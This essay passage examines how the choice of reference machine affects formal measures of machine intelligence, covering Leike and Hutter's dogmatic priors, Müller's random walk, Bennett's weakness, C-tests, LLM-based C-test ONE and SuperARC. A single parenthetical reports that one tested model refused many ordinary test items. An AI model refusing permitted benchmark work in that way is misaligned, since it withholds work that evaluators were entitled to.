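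He adds that, even on natural machines, a finite list of environments accounts for all but a tiny part of the score, because the weights have a finite sum. A few lucky moves in simple, heavily weighted environments may therefore give a poor agent a lead that a better agent cannot make up in harder ones. He also questions whether short programs deserve extra weight. Occam's razor favours short programs in Solomonoff's method, where programs are answers, but the intelligence measure uses programs as questions, and a longer question is arguably a better test.

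### How a universal prior can make AIXI stupid

Hutter himself helped to prove the most damaging results. He and Jan Leike start from the definition of a universal prior, which only has to give every computable environment some positive weight, keep the total at or below 1, and let a program approximate each weight from below. Their mixing lemma says that someone can take any such prior, shrink all its weights by a common factor, hand the freed weight to one favourite environment, and still have a universal prior. If $\xi$ is the original weighted mixture of environments and $\rho$ is the favourite, the new mixture is

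$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

with $q$ greater than 0 and $q + q'$ at most 1. The favourite may get 99% of the weight, because the definition requires only that the others get something.

AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure share a reference machine. An example built around its first action, $a$, shows how the choice of machine affects it. In this example, one environment never gives any reward if the agent begins with $a$, and always gives the maximum reward if it begins with anything else. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes hell and heaven, and scale rewards so that hell is worth 0 and heaven 1. This environment gets a weight of 0.99, and all the ordinary weights share the remaining 0.01.

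| Agent | From the new environment | From all the others | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which begins with $a$ | 0 | between 0 and 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| Any agent that begins with another action | 0.99 | between 0 and 0.01 | at least 0.99 |

This is Corollary 14 in their paper, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01. The measure now depends almost entirely on the agent's first action. If there are only two actions, an agent that chooses its first by coin toss will average about 0.5, well above AIXI's score. The definition of a universal prior allows this, because every computable environment still has some weight.

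A subtler construction, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, changes AIXI's behaviour instead of the test. It starts with any policy that a program can compute, however bad. The prior then gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell, where it gets no reward, as soon as it deviates. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, this environment's share is 1/1.01, or about 99%, and the ordinary mixture has the other 1%. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099 to AIXI, because only the ordinary mixture offers any reward for it. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts a future reward above 0.01 for doing so.

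More experience doesn't help, because while AIXI obeys, the threatening environment makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture. No observation can count against it, so its weight stays at 99%. The invariance theorem protects prediction but not action because someone who predicts the next bit of a sequence learns the right answer whatever they guessed, while an agent never learns what would have followed an action it didn't take. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and so earns a third of the available reward, which is less than random guessing would earn. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does equally badly. The threat fails only if AIXI cares about nothing beyond the next reward, since hell would begin after that.

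Corollary 13 shows that, under a fixed measure, giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Corollary 15 changes the measure instead, and shows that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior puts the policy's score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective", meaning that it depends on the choice of machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory.

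They mention a partial fix, which is to make the agent explore more. In every computable environment, the average performance of an agent called BayesExp approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and an agent can meet the same standard by entering a trap where no action brings much reward. Exploration also leaves the measure itself unchanged, so a 99% weight on one opening move would still be 99%.

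### Excluding contrived machines

A defender of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. But the defender still needs a rule that excludes them. The obvious rule is that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine must be able to imitate each other using short translators. A machine with tiny programs for bizarre environments ought to fail this test. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the translator lengths for their own machines.

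| Constructed machine | Extra bits for the ordinary machine to imitate it | Extra bits for it to imitate the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of $m$ steps | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior, policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of a description of the ordinary machine in its own code. The indifference prior is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Each program on the machine that defines this prior begins with an $m$-bit key that scrambles the agent's actions. Since all keys have the same weight, no action does better than any other, and every agent gets the same score, much as in the No Free Lunch theorem. This machine is easy to reject because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps even the simplest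 environment needs a program of over a million bits.

The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. It can imitate the ordinary machine with 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and with 20 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and the last two are very short for a policy such as doing nothing. Two independently designed programming languages would probably need far more than 7 bits to imitate each other. A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would therefore also exclude many machines that nobody considers contrived.

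Leike and Hutter point out a more basic flaw in a limit on translators in both directions. The limit measures distance from an ordinary machine, so somebody still has to say which machine that is. The protection is also weak even when everyone agrees on the machine. If every permitted machine is within 7 bits of the agreed one, any weight may rise or fall by a factor of up to 128. Agent A's overall lead over agent B is then sure to survive a change of machine if the sum of A's weighted leads, in the environments where it does better, is more than $128^2$, or 16,384, times the same sum for B. Agents of roughly similar ability won't meet that condition.

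Hibbard would choose the machine on practical grounds. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with a lower and an upper limit on program length. The limits leave a finite number of environments, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and the lower limit stops a few very short programs from deciding the result. He had first tried a more neutral approach, giving equal weight to all finite-state machines of the same size that never return to an earlier state, a condition he thinks the physical universe meets. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, so a measure that distinguishes between agents needs some preference for predictable environments.

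His proposal would probably work well enough as a test, and it excludes the dogmatic machine only because no popular language has a one-bit command for hell. But the resulting measure has no claim to being natural. Hibbard chose numerical operations because they skew the environments "toward similarity with the physical world", which is a choice made by people who live in that world. The choice among ordinary languages also matters. If a translator between two of them took only 100 characters, or 800 bits, the invariance theorem would still allow their weights to differ by a factor of $2^{800}$.

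### A random walk through all computers

Müller tried to find a natural computer without choosing one himself. His modified computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary computer must read the whole million-digit string to imitate the modified one. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally harder to imitate than natural ones. If so, a process in which computers imitate one another at random should reach the natural ones more often.

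He set up the process as a random walk. The walk starts at any universal computer, which reads a random bit. After reading it, the computer will treat the rest of its input exactly as some other computer would, and the walk moves to that computer. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares would form a stationary distribution that did not depend on where the walk began. Averaging over all computers with these shares as weights would then give a version of Kolmogorov complexity that did not depend on anyone's choice of computer.

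Müller proved that no such distribution exists. His proof uses an endless chain of universal computers $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. Computer $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The walk therefore has a 1/2 chance of leaving the chain at $M_1$, a 1/4 chance at $M_2$ and a 1/8 chance at $M_3$. The chance that it never leaves is

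$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.289$$

Every universal computer can imitate $M_1$, so a walk from any starting computer may enter the chain. Each time the walk reaches $M_1$, there is at least a 28.9% chance that it never returns. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each computer falls to zero. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly produces a slightly altered copy of itself.

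Smaller families of computers can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a particular bit string resets every computer in the family to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning there. But somebody has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also showed that no family can be the uniquely natural one. If a family has a stationary distribution, some reversible, computable relabelling of everything its computers print, such as swapping 0s and 1s, gives another family that works equally well but assigns the same probabilities to different strings.

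Müller thinks this ambiguity will defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine. The same thing can be encoded as a string in many ways. A physicist describing the particles in a box of gas may list the positions or the velocities first, and may write the numbers in various formats. Each encoding is a relabelling of the others, and the same state of the gas may be simpler in one than in another. A probability distribution that did not favour some encoding would have to treat all the labels alike. It would then give each string the same probability as infinitely many others, so every probability would be zero.

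This argument covers all possible attempts, and only parts of it are theorems. Admitting only simple relabellings would exclude the ones that turn a million coin tosses into a short string, but deciding which relabellings are simple requires a measure of simplicity, which the reference machine was supposed to provide. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, links this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to us because its definition needs a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

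### Averaging over machines

Even without a natural distribution, someone could pick a reasonable one and average over machines in the hope of diluting the contrived ones. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, develops this idea for prediction. Young gives each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $\mathcal{H}(U_i)$ and averages their probabilities for a string $x$:

$$P_{\mathcal{H}}(x) = \sum_i \mathcal{H}(U_i)\, P_{U_i}(x)$$

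The set of weights $\mathcal{H}$ is a hyperprior, a prior over priors.

Young's main theorem shows that these averages are exactly the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's original predictors. If one machine gives a string a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.4, an equal blend gives it 0.3. The theorem implies that some single universal machine gives that string 0.3 and also matches the blend on every other string. Averaging over machines is therefore another way of choosing a machine. Young accepts this, and writes that the method depends on the hyperprior "in the same way" as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. This is a bigger obstacle to avoiding the choice than Müller's result, which showed that one particular average does not exist. Young's theorem covers every average that includes all the universal machines and has computably approximable weights.

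One real advantage of the hyperprior is that it can learn from a set of separate examples. After each example, every machine's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that example, so the machines that predicted well end up with most of the weight. The total excess error has a fixed limit, as it does for Solomonoff's method on a single sequence, so the average per example falls towards zero.

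A measure of intelligence has no such examples unless someone supplies a sample of environments and declares it representative. The sample would then increasingly determine the weights, and the original choice of machine would matter less. This might be a good way to build a test, but its justification would have to come from the source of the sample, not from mathematics alone.

### Claims that hold on every machine

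Müller eventually gave up looking for the right machine. *Law without law* proposes that algorithmic probability determines what any observer will experience next. Each universal machine gives a different set of probabilities, and Müller counts as predictions only those statements that come out the same for all of them. One may use any machine but must then stick to it. McQueen and Müller (2026) keep the same rule in *Realism about the external world*, a structured debate about whether reality consists of a physical world.

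Müller can still make some claims under this rule. For example, if a regularity that a program can check has held for long enough, the probability that it will hold next time approaches 1 on every machine. The problem of relabelling also disappears, because swapping 0s and 1s changes each set of probabilities but not the collection of sets as a whole. However, the rule doesn't give a number for "long enough", which depends on the machine, and an imaginary critic in the paper complains about this. Müller answers that nature may not contain enough structure to fix the number, just as quantum theory does not fix where a single photon will go.

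The same rule would leave almost nothing if applied to intelligence. If two agents sometimes act differently after the same history, some computable environment leads both to that history and from then on rewards the first and punishes the second. The first agent scores higher on a machine that gives this environment enough weight, and the second scores higher on a machine that gives enough weight to the environment with the rewards and punishments swapped. So no ranking of the two holds on every machine. Leike and Hutter also prove, for much the same reason, that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. Müller's predictions survive a change of machine because they concern what happens as evidence accumulates and outweighs the constant $c$. An intelligence score is a fixed sum, so no growing body of evidence outweighs the constant.

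### Bennett's argument about interpreters

Computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem is complexity itself. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) expresses Leike and Hutter's result as three functions. Let $f_1$ be a piece of software, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ the world in which it pursues its goals. The outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a claim that $f_1$ is intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies $f_2$. Bennett compares the idea of an intelligent program with no particular hardware to Descartes's idea of a mind separate from the body.

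Bennett (2024) goes further in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that without an interpreter everything is equally simple. In his formal system, a fact is the set of possible world states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts, a statement combines facts from the vocabulary, and a statement's complexity is the number of facts in it. Suppose fact $a$ holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact $b$ holds in states 1, 3 and 4. With only $a$ and $b$ in the vocabulary, it takes two facts to say that the world is in state 1 or 4. But "state 1 or 4" is itself a set of states, so a vocabulary that contains every possible fact includes a single fact for it. The same is true of any statement, so with the full vocabulary every statement has a complexity of 1, and complexity can't distinguish a good hypothesis from a bad one.

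In practice, simple hypotheses often do generalise better. Bennett's explanation is that real vocabularies are finite, and engineers and natural selection tend to produce ones in which widely useful things are short to express. Simplicity then accompanies usefulness without causing it. He compares this to the way people collected by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people, because serious injury makes them more likely both to need an ambulance and to die.

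Bennett replaces simplicity with "weakness", which he measures by counting a statement's completions. These are the ways of adding facts from the vocabulary to the statement without contradiction, including adding none. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, a learner should choose the one with the most completions, because it commits the learner to no more than the examples require. Bennett reports that in earlier experiments this choice improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest policy. He also cites proofs that no other rule needs fewer examples on average, if all the tasks the vocabulary can express are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that any other would mean the environment favoured some goals over others.

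The criticism of complexity is convincing, and fits what Müller found about relabelling. But the replacement has the same problem, because the number of completions also depends on the vocabulary. In the example, $a$ and $b$ are equally weak. Adding one more fact to the vocabulary makes one weaker than the other, and which one depends on the fact.

| Vocabulary | Completions of $a$ | Completions of $b$ |
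|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| $a$, $b$ and "state 2" | 3 | 2 |
| $a$, $b$ and "state 3" | 2 | 3 |

The assumption of equally likely tasks has the same weakness as the equal weights on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, since the vocabulary determines what counts as a separate task. Bennett could reply that the full vocabulary removes the arbitrariness, but he accepts that any system people can build has a finite vocabulary, and that this puts his upper limit on intelligence out of reach. Even with the full vocabulary, if there are finitely many states, the weakness of a single fact depends only on how many of them it allows, so somebody still has to decide what counts as one state.

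## Tests built on program complexity and what they show

Nobody can use Legg and Hutter's formula directly as a test, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A short program that has run for a year may still print the right answer tomorrow, so one can rarely rule out a shorter program. Researchers who wanted a working test turned to a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. Their tests offer some evidence on how much the choice of reference machine changes the ranking of real systems.

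### Counting time as well as length

Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes. Suppose a 20-bit program prints $x$ after 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program prints it after 8. The first program is shorter, but its total is 30 and the second's is only 28.

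The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. It finds program $p$ within roughly $2^{l(p)} \times \tau(p)$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)$. So $Kt$ measures how long a blind search for the answer would take, and each extra bit doubles that time.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable. If one program has a total of 28, any better one must be shorter than 28 bits and finish within $2^{28}$ steps. That leaves a finite number of programs to try, though often far too many in practice.

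### The C-test of 1998

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used $Kt$ to build the C-test, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests. Their reference machine was a very simple computer with three registers, each holding one symbol. They searched through the machine's short programs and used the $Kt$ of each series as its difficulty.

They also rejected any series that programs of similar length would continue in different ways. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "the $n$th letter $n$ times" gives c next, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. A rival like the quartic formula for 2, 4, 6, 8 does not disqualify that series, because the formula needs a longer program than $2k$, at least on an ordinary machine.

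Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the scoring rule as

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^e s_h$$

where $s_h$ is the share of series at difficulty $h$ that $\pi$ continues correctly, and $e$ sets how much extra credit the harder ones earn. In preliminary experiments, people's success fell as difficulty rose and was very low from difficulty 8 onwards. Their results also correlated with their scores on an IQ test.

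Measuring difficulty does not determine how much weight each difficulty level should get. Suppose system A continues every series up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, while system B continues half the series at each difficulty from 1 to 7. If $e$ is 0, A outscores B 4 to 3.5. If $e$ is 1, B outscores A 14 to 10. Hernández-Orallo accepts that the choice between two such profiles depends on "what we may be interested in when evaluating the systems".

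Hernández-Orallo disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. In a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so both have the same complexity. In an interactive environment, the environment and the solution can differ in complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's example of a complicated environment that rewards every agent. Hernández-Orallo therefore bases difficulty on the complexity of the solution. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) acknowledges that this still depends on the reference machine. But he argues that the invariance theorem limits the machine's effect on complexities more than its effect on weights of $2^{-K}$, which can produce "virtually any performance measure" with a suitable machine.

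### Sampling programs at random

The C-test doesn't require test-takers to explore or act. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011; formally published in 2013) kept the interactive environments of the original formula. Its reference machine was an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols.

They avoided calculating complexity, which by their account had required the C-test to run over 2 trillion programs for a single 15-symbol program. Instead, they generated programs at random and ran each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often this way, so an agent's plain average reward already gives simpler environments more weight. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in any round. They ran each of the others twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

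Six agents took the test. In trials of 100,000 rounds they finished in the order Legg and Veness expected:

1. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI
2. HLQ(λ), Q(λ) and Q(0), three versions of a standard method for learning which action pays best in each situation
3. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward
4. Random

MC-AIXI learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter trials, but the other agents stayed in the same order. The results were also "qualitatively the same" when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of observations and rewards.

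These are small changes to one machine, the only one Legg and Veness say they tried. The agents were also easy to rank. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate. Many broad tests would therefore probably put them in the same order.

Legg and Hutter asked how people would compare with simple learning algorithms. In another experiment that Legg and Veness mention, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested both in small random environments with three, six or nine states, and people did no better than a basic version of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. If so, the choice of environments can decide whether a person outscores a very simple program.

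### Language models as reference machines

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to test any intelligent system, whether human, animal, artificial or extraterrestrial. They described their test as "not anthropomorphic" and based it entirely on computational ideas. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) instead builds human culture into the reference machine. The new test, C-test ONE, is meant to produce questions whose difficulty is known before any person or machine can solve them.

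Its reference machine is a large language model, and its programs are prompts in ordinary language. The length of a prompt measures how improbable it is under the model, not how many words it has. A language model processes text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token with a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits, and the length of a prompt is the sum over its tokens. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a short program for a long list of names, which the three-register machine would have had to spell out letter by letter.

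If $t$ stands for the terms shown and $s$ for the terms that follow, the difficulty of the item under model $M$ is

$$Kt_M(s \mid t) = \min_p \{\, c_M(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau_M(p \mid t) : M(p \mid t) = s \,\}$$

where $p$ is a hint, $c_M(p \mid t)$ is its cost to a model that has already read $t$, and $\tau_M$ is the number of tokens the model uses to reach the answer. If the model can continue the series without help, the hint costs nothing and only the time remains.

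The test has five stages:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule for a series on some theme, such as chess openings, with a target number of facts to recall and operations to apply.
2. The same model runs the rule several times. The item is valid if the results agree.
3. Gemini writes shorter versions of the rule, along with rival rules that fit the terms shown but then diverge. The pipeline shows more terms until every rival costs clearly more than the cheapest correct rule.
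4. The reference machine tries to continue the series with various hints. If one works, the item is certified, and the cheapest working hint sets its difficulty.
5. The models under test see the series without any hint and must give the next five terms. They get three attempts, and each counts only if all five terms are right.

One item lists a Michelin star rating, a basic taste and a day of the week in turn, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The item shows 13 terms, including four tastes, and the next term is the fifth taste, umami. With Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, as the reference machine, the hint "basic tastes" took 30.8 bits and failed because the model returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The hint "5 basic tastes" took 31.6 bits and worked. The model used 1,184 tokens, which added 10.2 bits and brought the difficulty to 41.8 bits. The tested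 models got 14 of their 36 attempts right, and their most common mistake was also to return to "sweet".

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others took the test, and Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with three reference machines. The correlation in the table compares the items' ranking by difficulty with their ranking by success rate. A value of −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate.

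| Reference machine | Items without a close rival | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with success (95% interval) | Hardest item, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 (−0.87 to −0.67) | 380 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 (−0.88 to −0.48) | 187 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 (−0.75 to −0.19) | 190 |

The six strongest models averaged 98% on items that measured below 50 bits under Qwen3-14B and 19% on those above 190 bits. A small model can therefore predict quite well which items much stronger models will fail.

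The evidence for this particular formula is weaker. Leaving out the running time, which Levin added, changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Counting just the characters in the stand-alone rule with the lowest complexity gives −0.70. Much of the result may arise because series with longer rules are harder to continue.

Little evidence supports the top of the scale, either. Only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits. Two of those ten have high values because Qwen3-14B could not recall certain lists, which the hint had to supply. The strongest models solved both items on most attempts.

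### How far the three machines agree

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results predicts 50% success. He concludes that the choice of reference machine "barely changes how the examinees are ranked". Across the twelve models tested, the rank correlation is 0.99 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as reference machines, 0.95 between Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, and 0.92 between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning.

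That is true of these three machines, but they are far from a random sample of universal computers. All three are language models trained on large amounts of human text, and two come from the same family. They also use the same 107 valid items, which one Gemini model wrote and checked. None of the three machines resembles the three-register machine, BF or the contrived machines that Leike and Hutter built.

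Given the examinees' answers, the choice of reference machine can change the ranking only slightly. Ranking the twelve models by the percentage of items they solved, which ignores item difficulty, gives almost the same order as ranking them by their abilities under Qwen3-14B. The two smallest models also raise the correlations because they score near zero on every machine.

The machines agree less at the top. Under Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about 9 bits and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 19. Under Phi-4-reasoning the three are level, at about 152 bits. (Fable refused many items, and a fallback model supplied roughly two fifths of its answers.)

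The difficulty of an individual item can also vary greatly between models. One item has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B and 103 under Phi-4-reasoning, and another has 97 bits under Qwen3-14B and 12 under Phi-4-reasoning. The abilities stay fairly stable because each difficulty is only a position on a scale, and the curve is fitted to dozens of items. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the first item's difference of 91 bits would change its weight by a factor of $2^{91}$. The agreement between rankings therefore gives no support to weights of $2^{-K}$.

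A reference machine's scale also seems to suit that machine best. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 items that both had certified. Each model's successes correlated more strongly with its own difficulty scale than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. The two scales worked about equally well for the twelve other models. He excludes reference machines from the ranking because of this pattern, though the sample is small and the two models ran under slightly different conditions.

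He also finds that abilities under different machines are roughly proportional. Those under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, just as temperatures in degrees Rankine are 1.8 times those in kelvin. This is good evidence that the three instruments are consistent, but consistency does not make their scale natural, just as it did not for Regnault's air thermometers.

### What a cultural reference machine gives up

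The theorems on machine dependence show that somebody has to choose a machine, and Hernández-Orallo chooses a language model because its measure of simplicity resembles ours. Information the model doesn't already contain takes bits to state, so an item based on common knowledge counts as easy. He regards this as a strength, because psychologists have long counted both stored knowledge and the ability to work out new patterns as parts of intelligence.

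But the test is no longer universal in the sense he and Dowe intended. A being from another planet could reason excellently and still fail the Michelin item because it didn't know what Monday is. People can also disagree about the right answer. Someone who learned at school that there are four basic tastes could follow the same rule, "stars, basic tastes, days", and continue with "sweet". Gemini did write a rival rule with the four classic Western tastes, but spelling that out took more bits than "basic tastes", which means five under the current convention in the model's training text, so that convention determined the answer.

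An item can also contain a cultural pattern that its writer missed. In one item, the hidden rule paired a counter with a repeating list of words, but the terms shown looked like the opening of "Mary had a little lamb", and the tested models continued the rhyme. Hernández-Orallo counts it as one of three items, out of 51, that have a simpler reading than the intended one. Removing flawed items of this kind strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

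He acknowledges that the items are in English and mostly reflect Western culture, and he proposes using other models for other languages and cultures. That would produce a family of measures, each natural to the people whose texts its model had learned from, with no mathematical basis for choosing which one to use when comparing two systems. This may be a sensible compromise for machines that are meant to work among people, but it makes the weighting depend on human interests, which a natural measure was supposed to avoid.

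### SuperARC and the attempt to exclude culture

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) starts from much the same theory but proposes a "human-agnostic" test. The researchers ask language models for a formula that reproduces a given sequence, and they equate understanding a sequence with compressing it. The models scored much higher on whole-number sequences than on strings of 0s and 1s. The researchers attribute this to memorised formulas, so they based the main ranking on the binary strings alone. They treat this kind of knowledge as contamination, while Hernández-Orallo counts it as part of ability.

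The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the share of answers that are correct and find a real pattern, $\rho_2$ the share that only list the positions of the 1s, and $\rho_3$ the share that print the whole string. Each $\delta$ measures how well the answers of that type compress the string. ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, with 0.042 out of 1. Newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, gave no correct answers and scored zero.

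The divisors of 10 and 100 reflect human judgement, though the binary strings may be free of human culture. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say they chose the divisors to favour models that do not just copy. ChatGPT-4.5 always listed positions and had a compression factor of 0.419, while one Gemini model always printed the string and had a factor of 0.762. That Gemini model would lead if all correct answers counted the same, but with the published divisors ChatGPT-4.5 leads by 0.042 to 0.008. There are good reasons not to reward copying, but when a short string has no pattern, a program that just prints it is about as short as possible.

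SuperARC gives a perfect score to the researchers' own method, which estimates a string's complexity by running a very large number of small programs. The same method supplies the compression factors, so the design guarantees it a perfect score. Choosing these programs also means choosing a reference machine, and using binary strings doesn't remove that choice.

Hernández-Orallo criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed list of sequences, failing to exclude those with more than one plausible continuation, and treating shared knowledge as something to remove. Given such narrow material, he is not surprised that language models mostly print the sequence back. In the paper, the researchers partly answer the first criticism by reporting that scores were stable when they resampled their 100 binary strings, and by arguing that raising the strings' complexity keeps the test open-ended. But stable scores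 on samples from one list do not show that a different list would give the same result. The second criticism matters for SuperARC's next-digit tasks but less for its main score, since a formula that reproduces a string is correct whatever would come next. The third criticism reflects a disagreement about what to measure.

According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, the results show that leading language models are "still far from AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also report that scores on human-centred benchmarks rose from ChatGPT-4.5 to ChatGPT-5 while the SuperARC score fell. They interpret the fall as a loss of basic reasoning ability. Someone who cares more about the other benchmarks could equally conclude that formulas for short binary strings are a poor guide to general ability. SuperARC's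 theory cannot settle this because it has no rule for weighing such strings against other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense.

Tests can also be built on foundations other than human text and binary strings. Legg and Veness thought that anyone using a complex reference machine should choose one that closely resembles the structure of the real world. A problem would then be as likely to come up in the test as in the real world.

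## Whether the physical world supplies the weighting

Legg and Veness's advice would give the weighting a source outside mathematics. If some situations occur far more often than others, a measure could weight each task by how often it comes up, and people with different interests would have to accept the same frequencies. There is good evidence that some situations do occur more often, but it is much harder to find anything in the world that settles what counts as doing well in them.

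### Why simple outcomes are common

An input-output map is any process that turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked how often each output appears when the inputs are random. For many maps, they found that the probability $P(x)$ of an output $x$ has a ceiling that falls steeply as the output gets more complex:

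$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(x)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of the output $x$, based on how well a standard compression method shortens $x$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $x$.

If the map has a short description, its common outputs have to be simple. Someone could run the map on every input and list the outputs with their frequencies. A code of about 11 bits would then pick out an output that one input in 1,024 produces, so the complexity of that output is at most about 11 bits plus the length of the map's description.

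One of their examples is RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of unit. The chain folds back on itself, and the order of the units determines which of them bond. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ possible chains of 55 units but only about $10^{13}$ patterns of bonds, and over half of the chains fold into fewer than one in a thousand of those patterns. Dingle and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.32 and $b$ at 3.2, so 10 extra units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of $2^{0.32 \times 10}$, or about 9. The estimated ceiling fitted the 20,000 random chains they folded by computer well.

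The preference for simplicity is real, but its strength varies from map to map.

| Map | $a$ | Fall in the ceiling for 10 more units of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 0.32 | 9 times |
| Model of a cell's daily rhythm | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Model of financial prices | 0.60 | 64 times |
| Model of plant growth | 0.13 | 2.5 times |
| Legg and Hutter's weights, for comparison | 1 | 1,024 times |

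Part of the variation comes from the method of estimating complexity, so these figures are not measurements of a single constant of nature. But anyone deriving task weights from the physical world would have to specify which map to use.

The formula also gives only an upper limit on how common an output can be. A simple output can be rare, and complex outputs can be common as a group because there are so many of them. In some maps, the most common outputs are not simple. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32-by-32 grid with 1s and −1s at random and used it to map one 32-bit string to another. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, yet these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. The grid contains about a thousand random choices, so the map has no short description and the argument above does not apply.

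It is still unknown how much of nature resembles RNA folding and how much resembles the random grid. Dingle and colleagues called this an open question in 2018, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still described it as undetermined in 2024. The list of systems confirmed to resemble RNA folding has grown, however. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, which extends the formula to changes from one biological form into another, includes protein structures, simple computing machines and neural networks among them. All these results assume random inputs, usually with every input equally likely. RNA in living cells has been through billions of years of selection, so its frequencies need not match those that random inputs produce.

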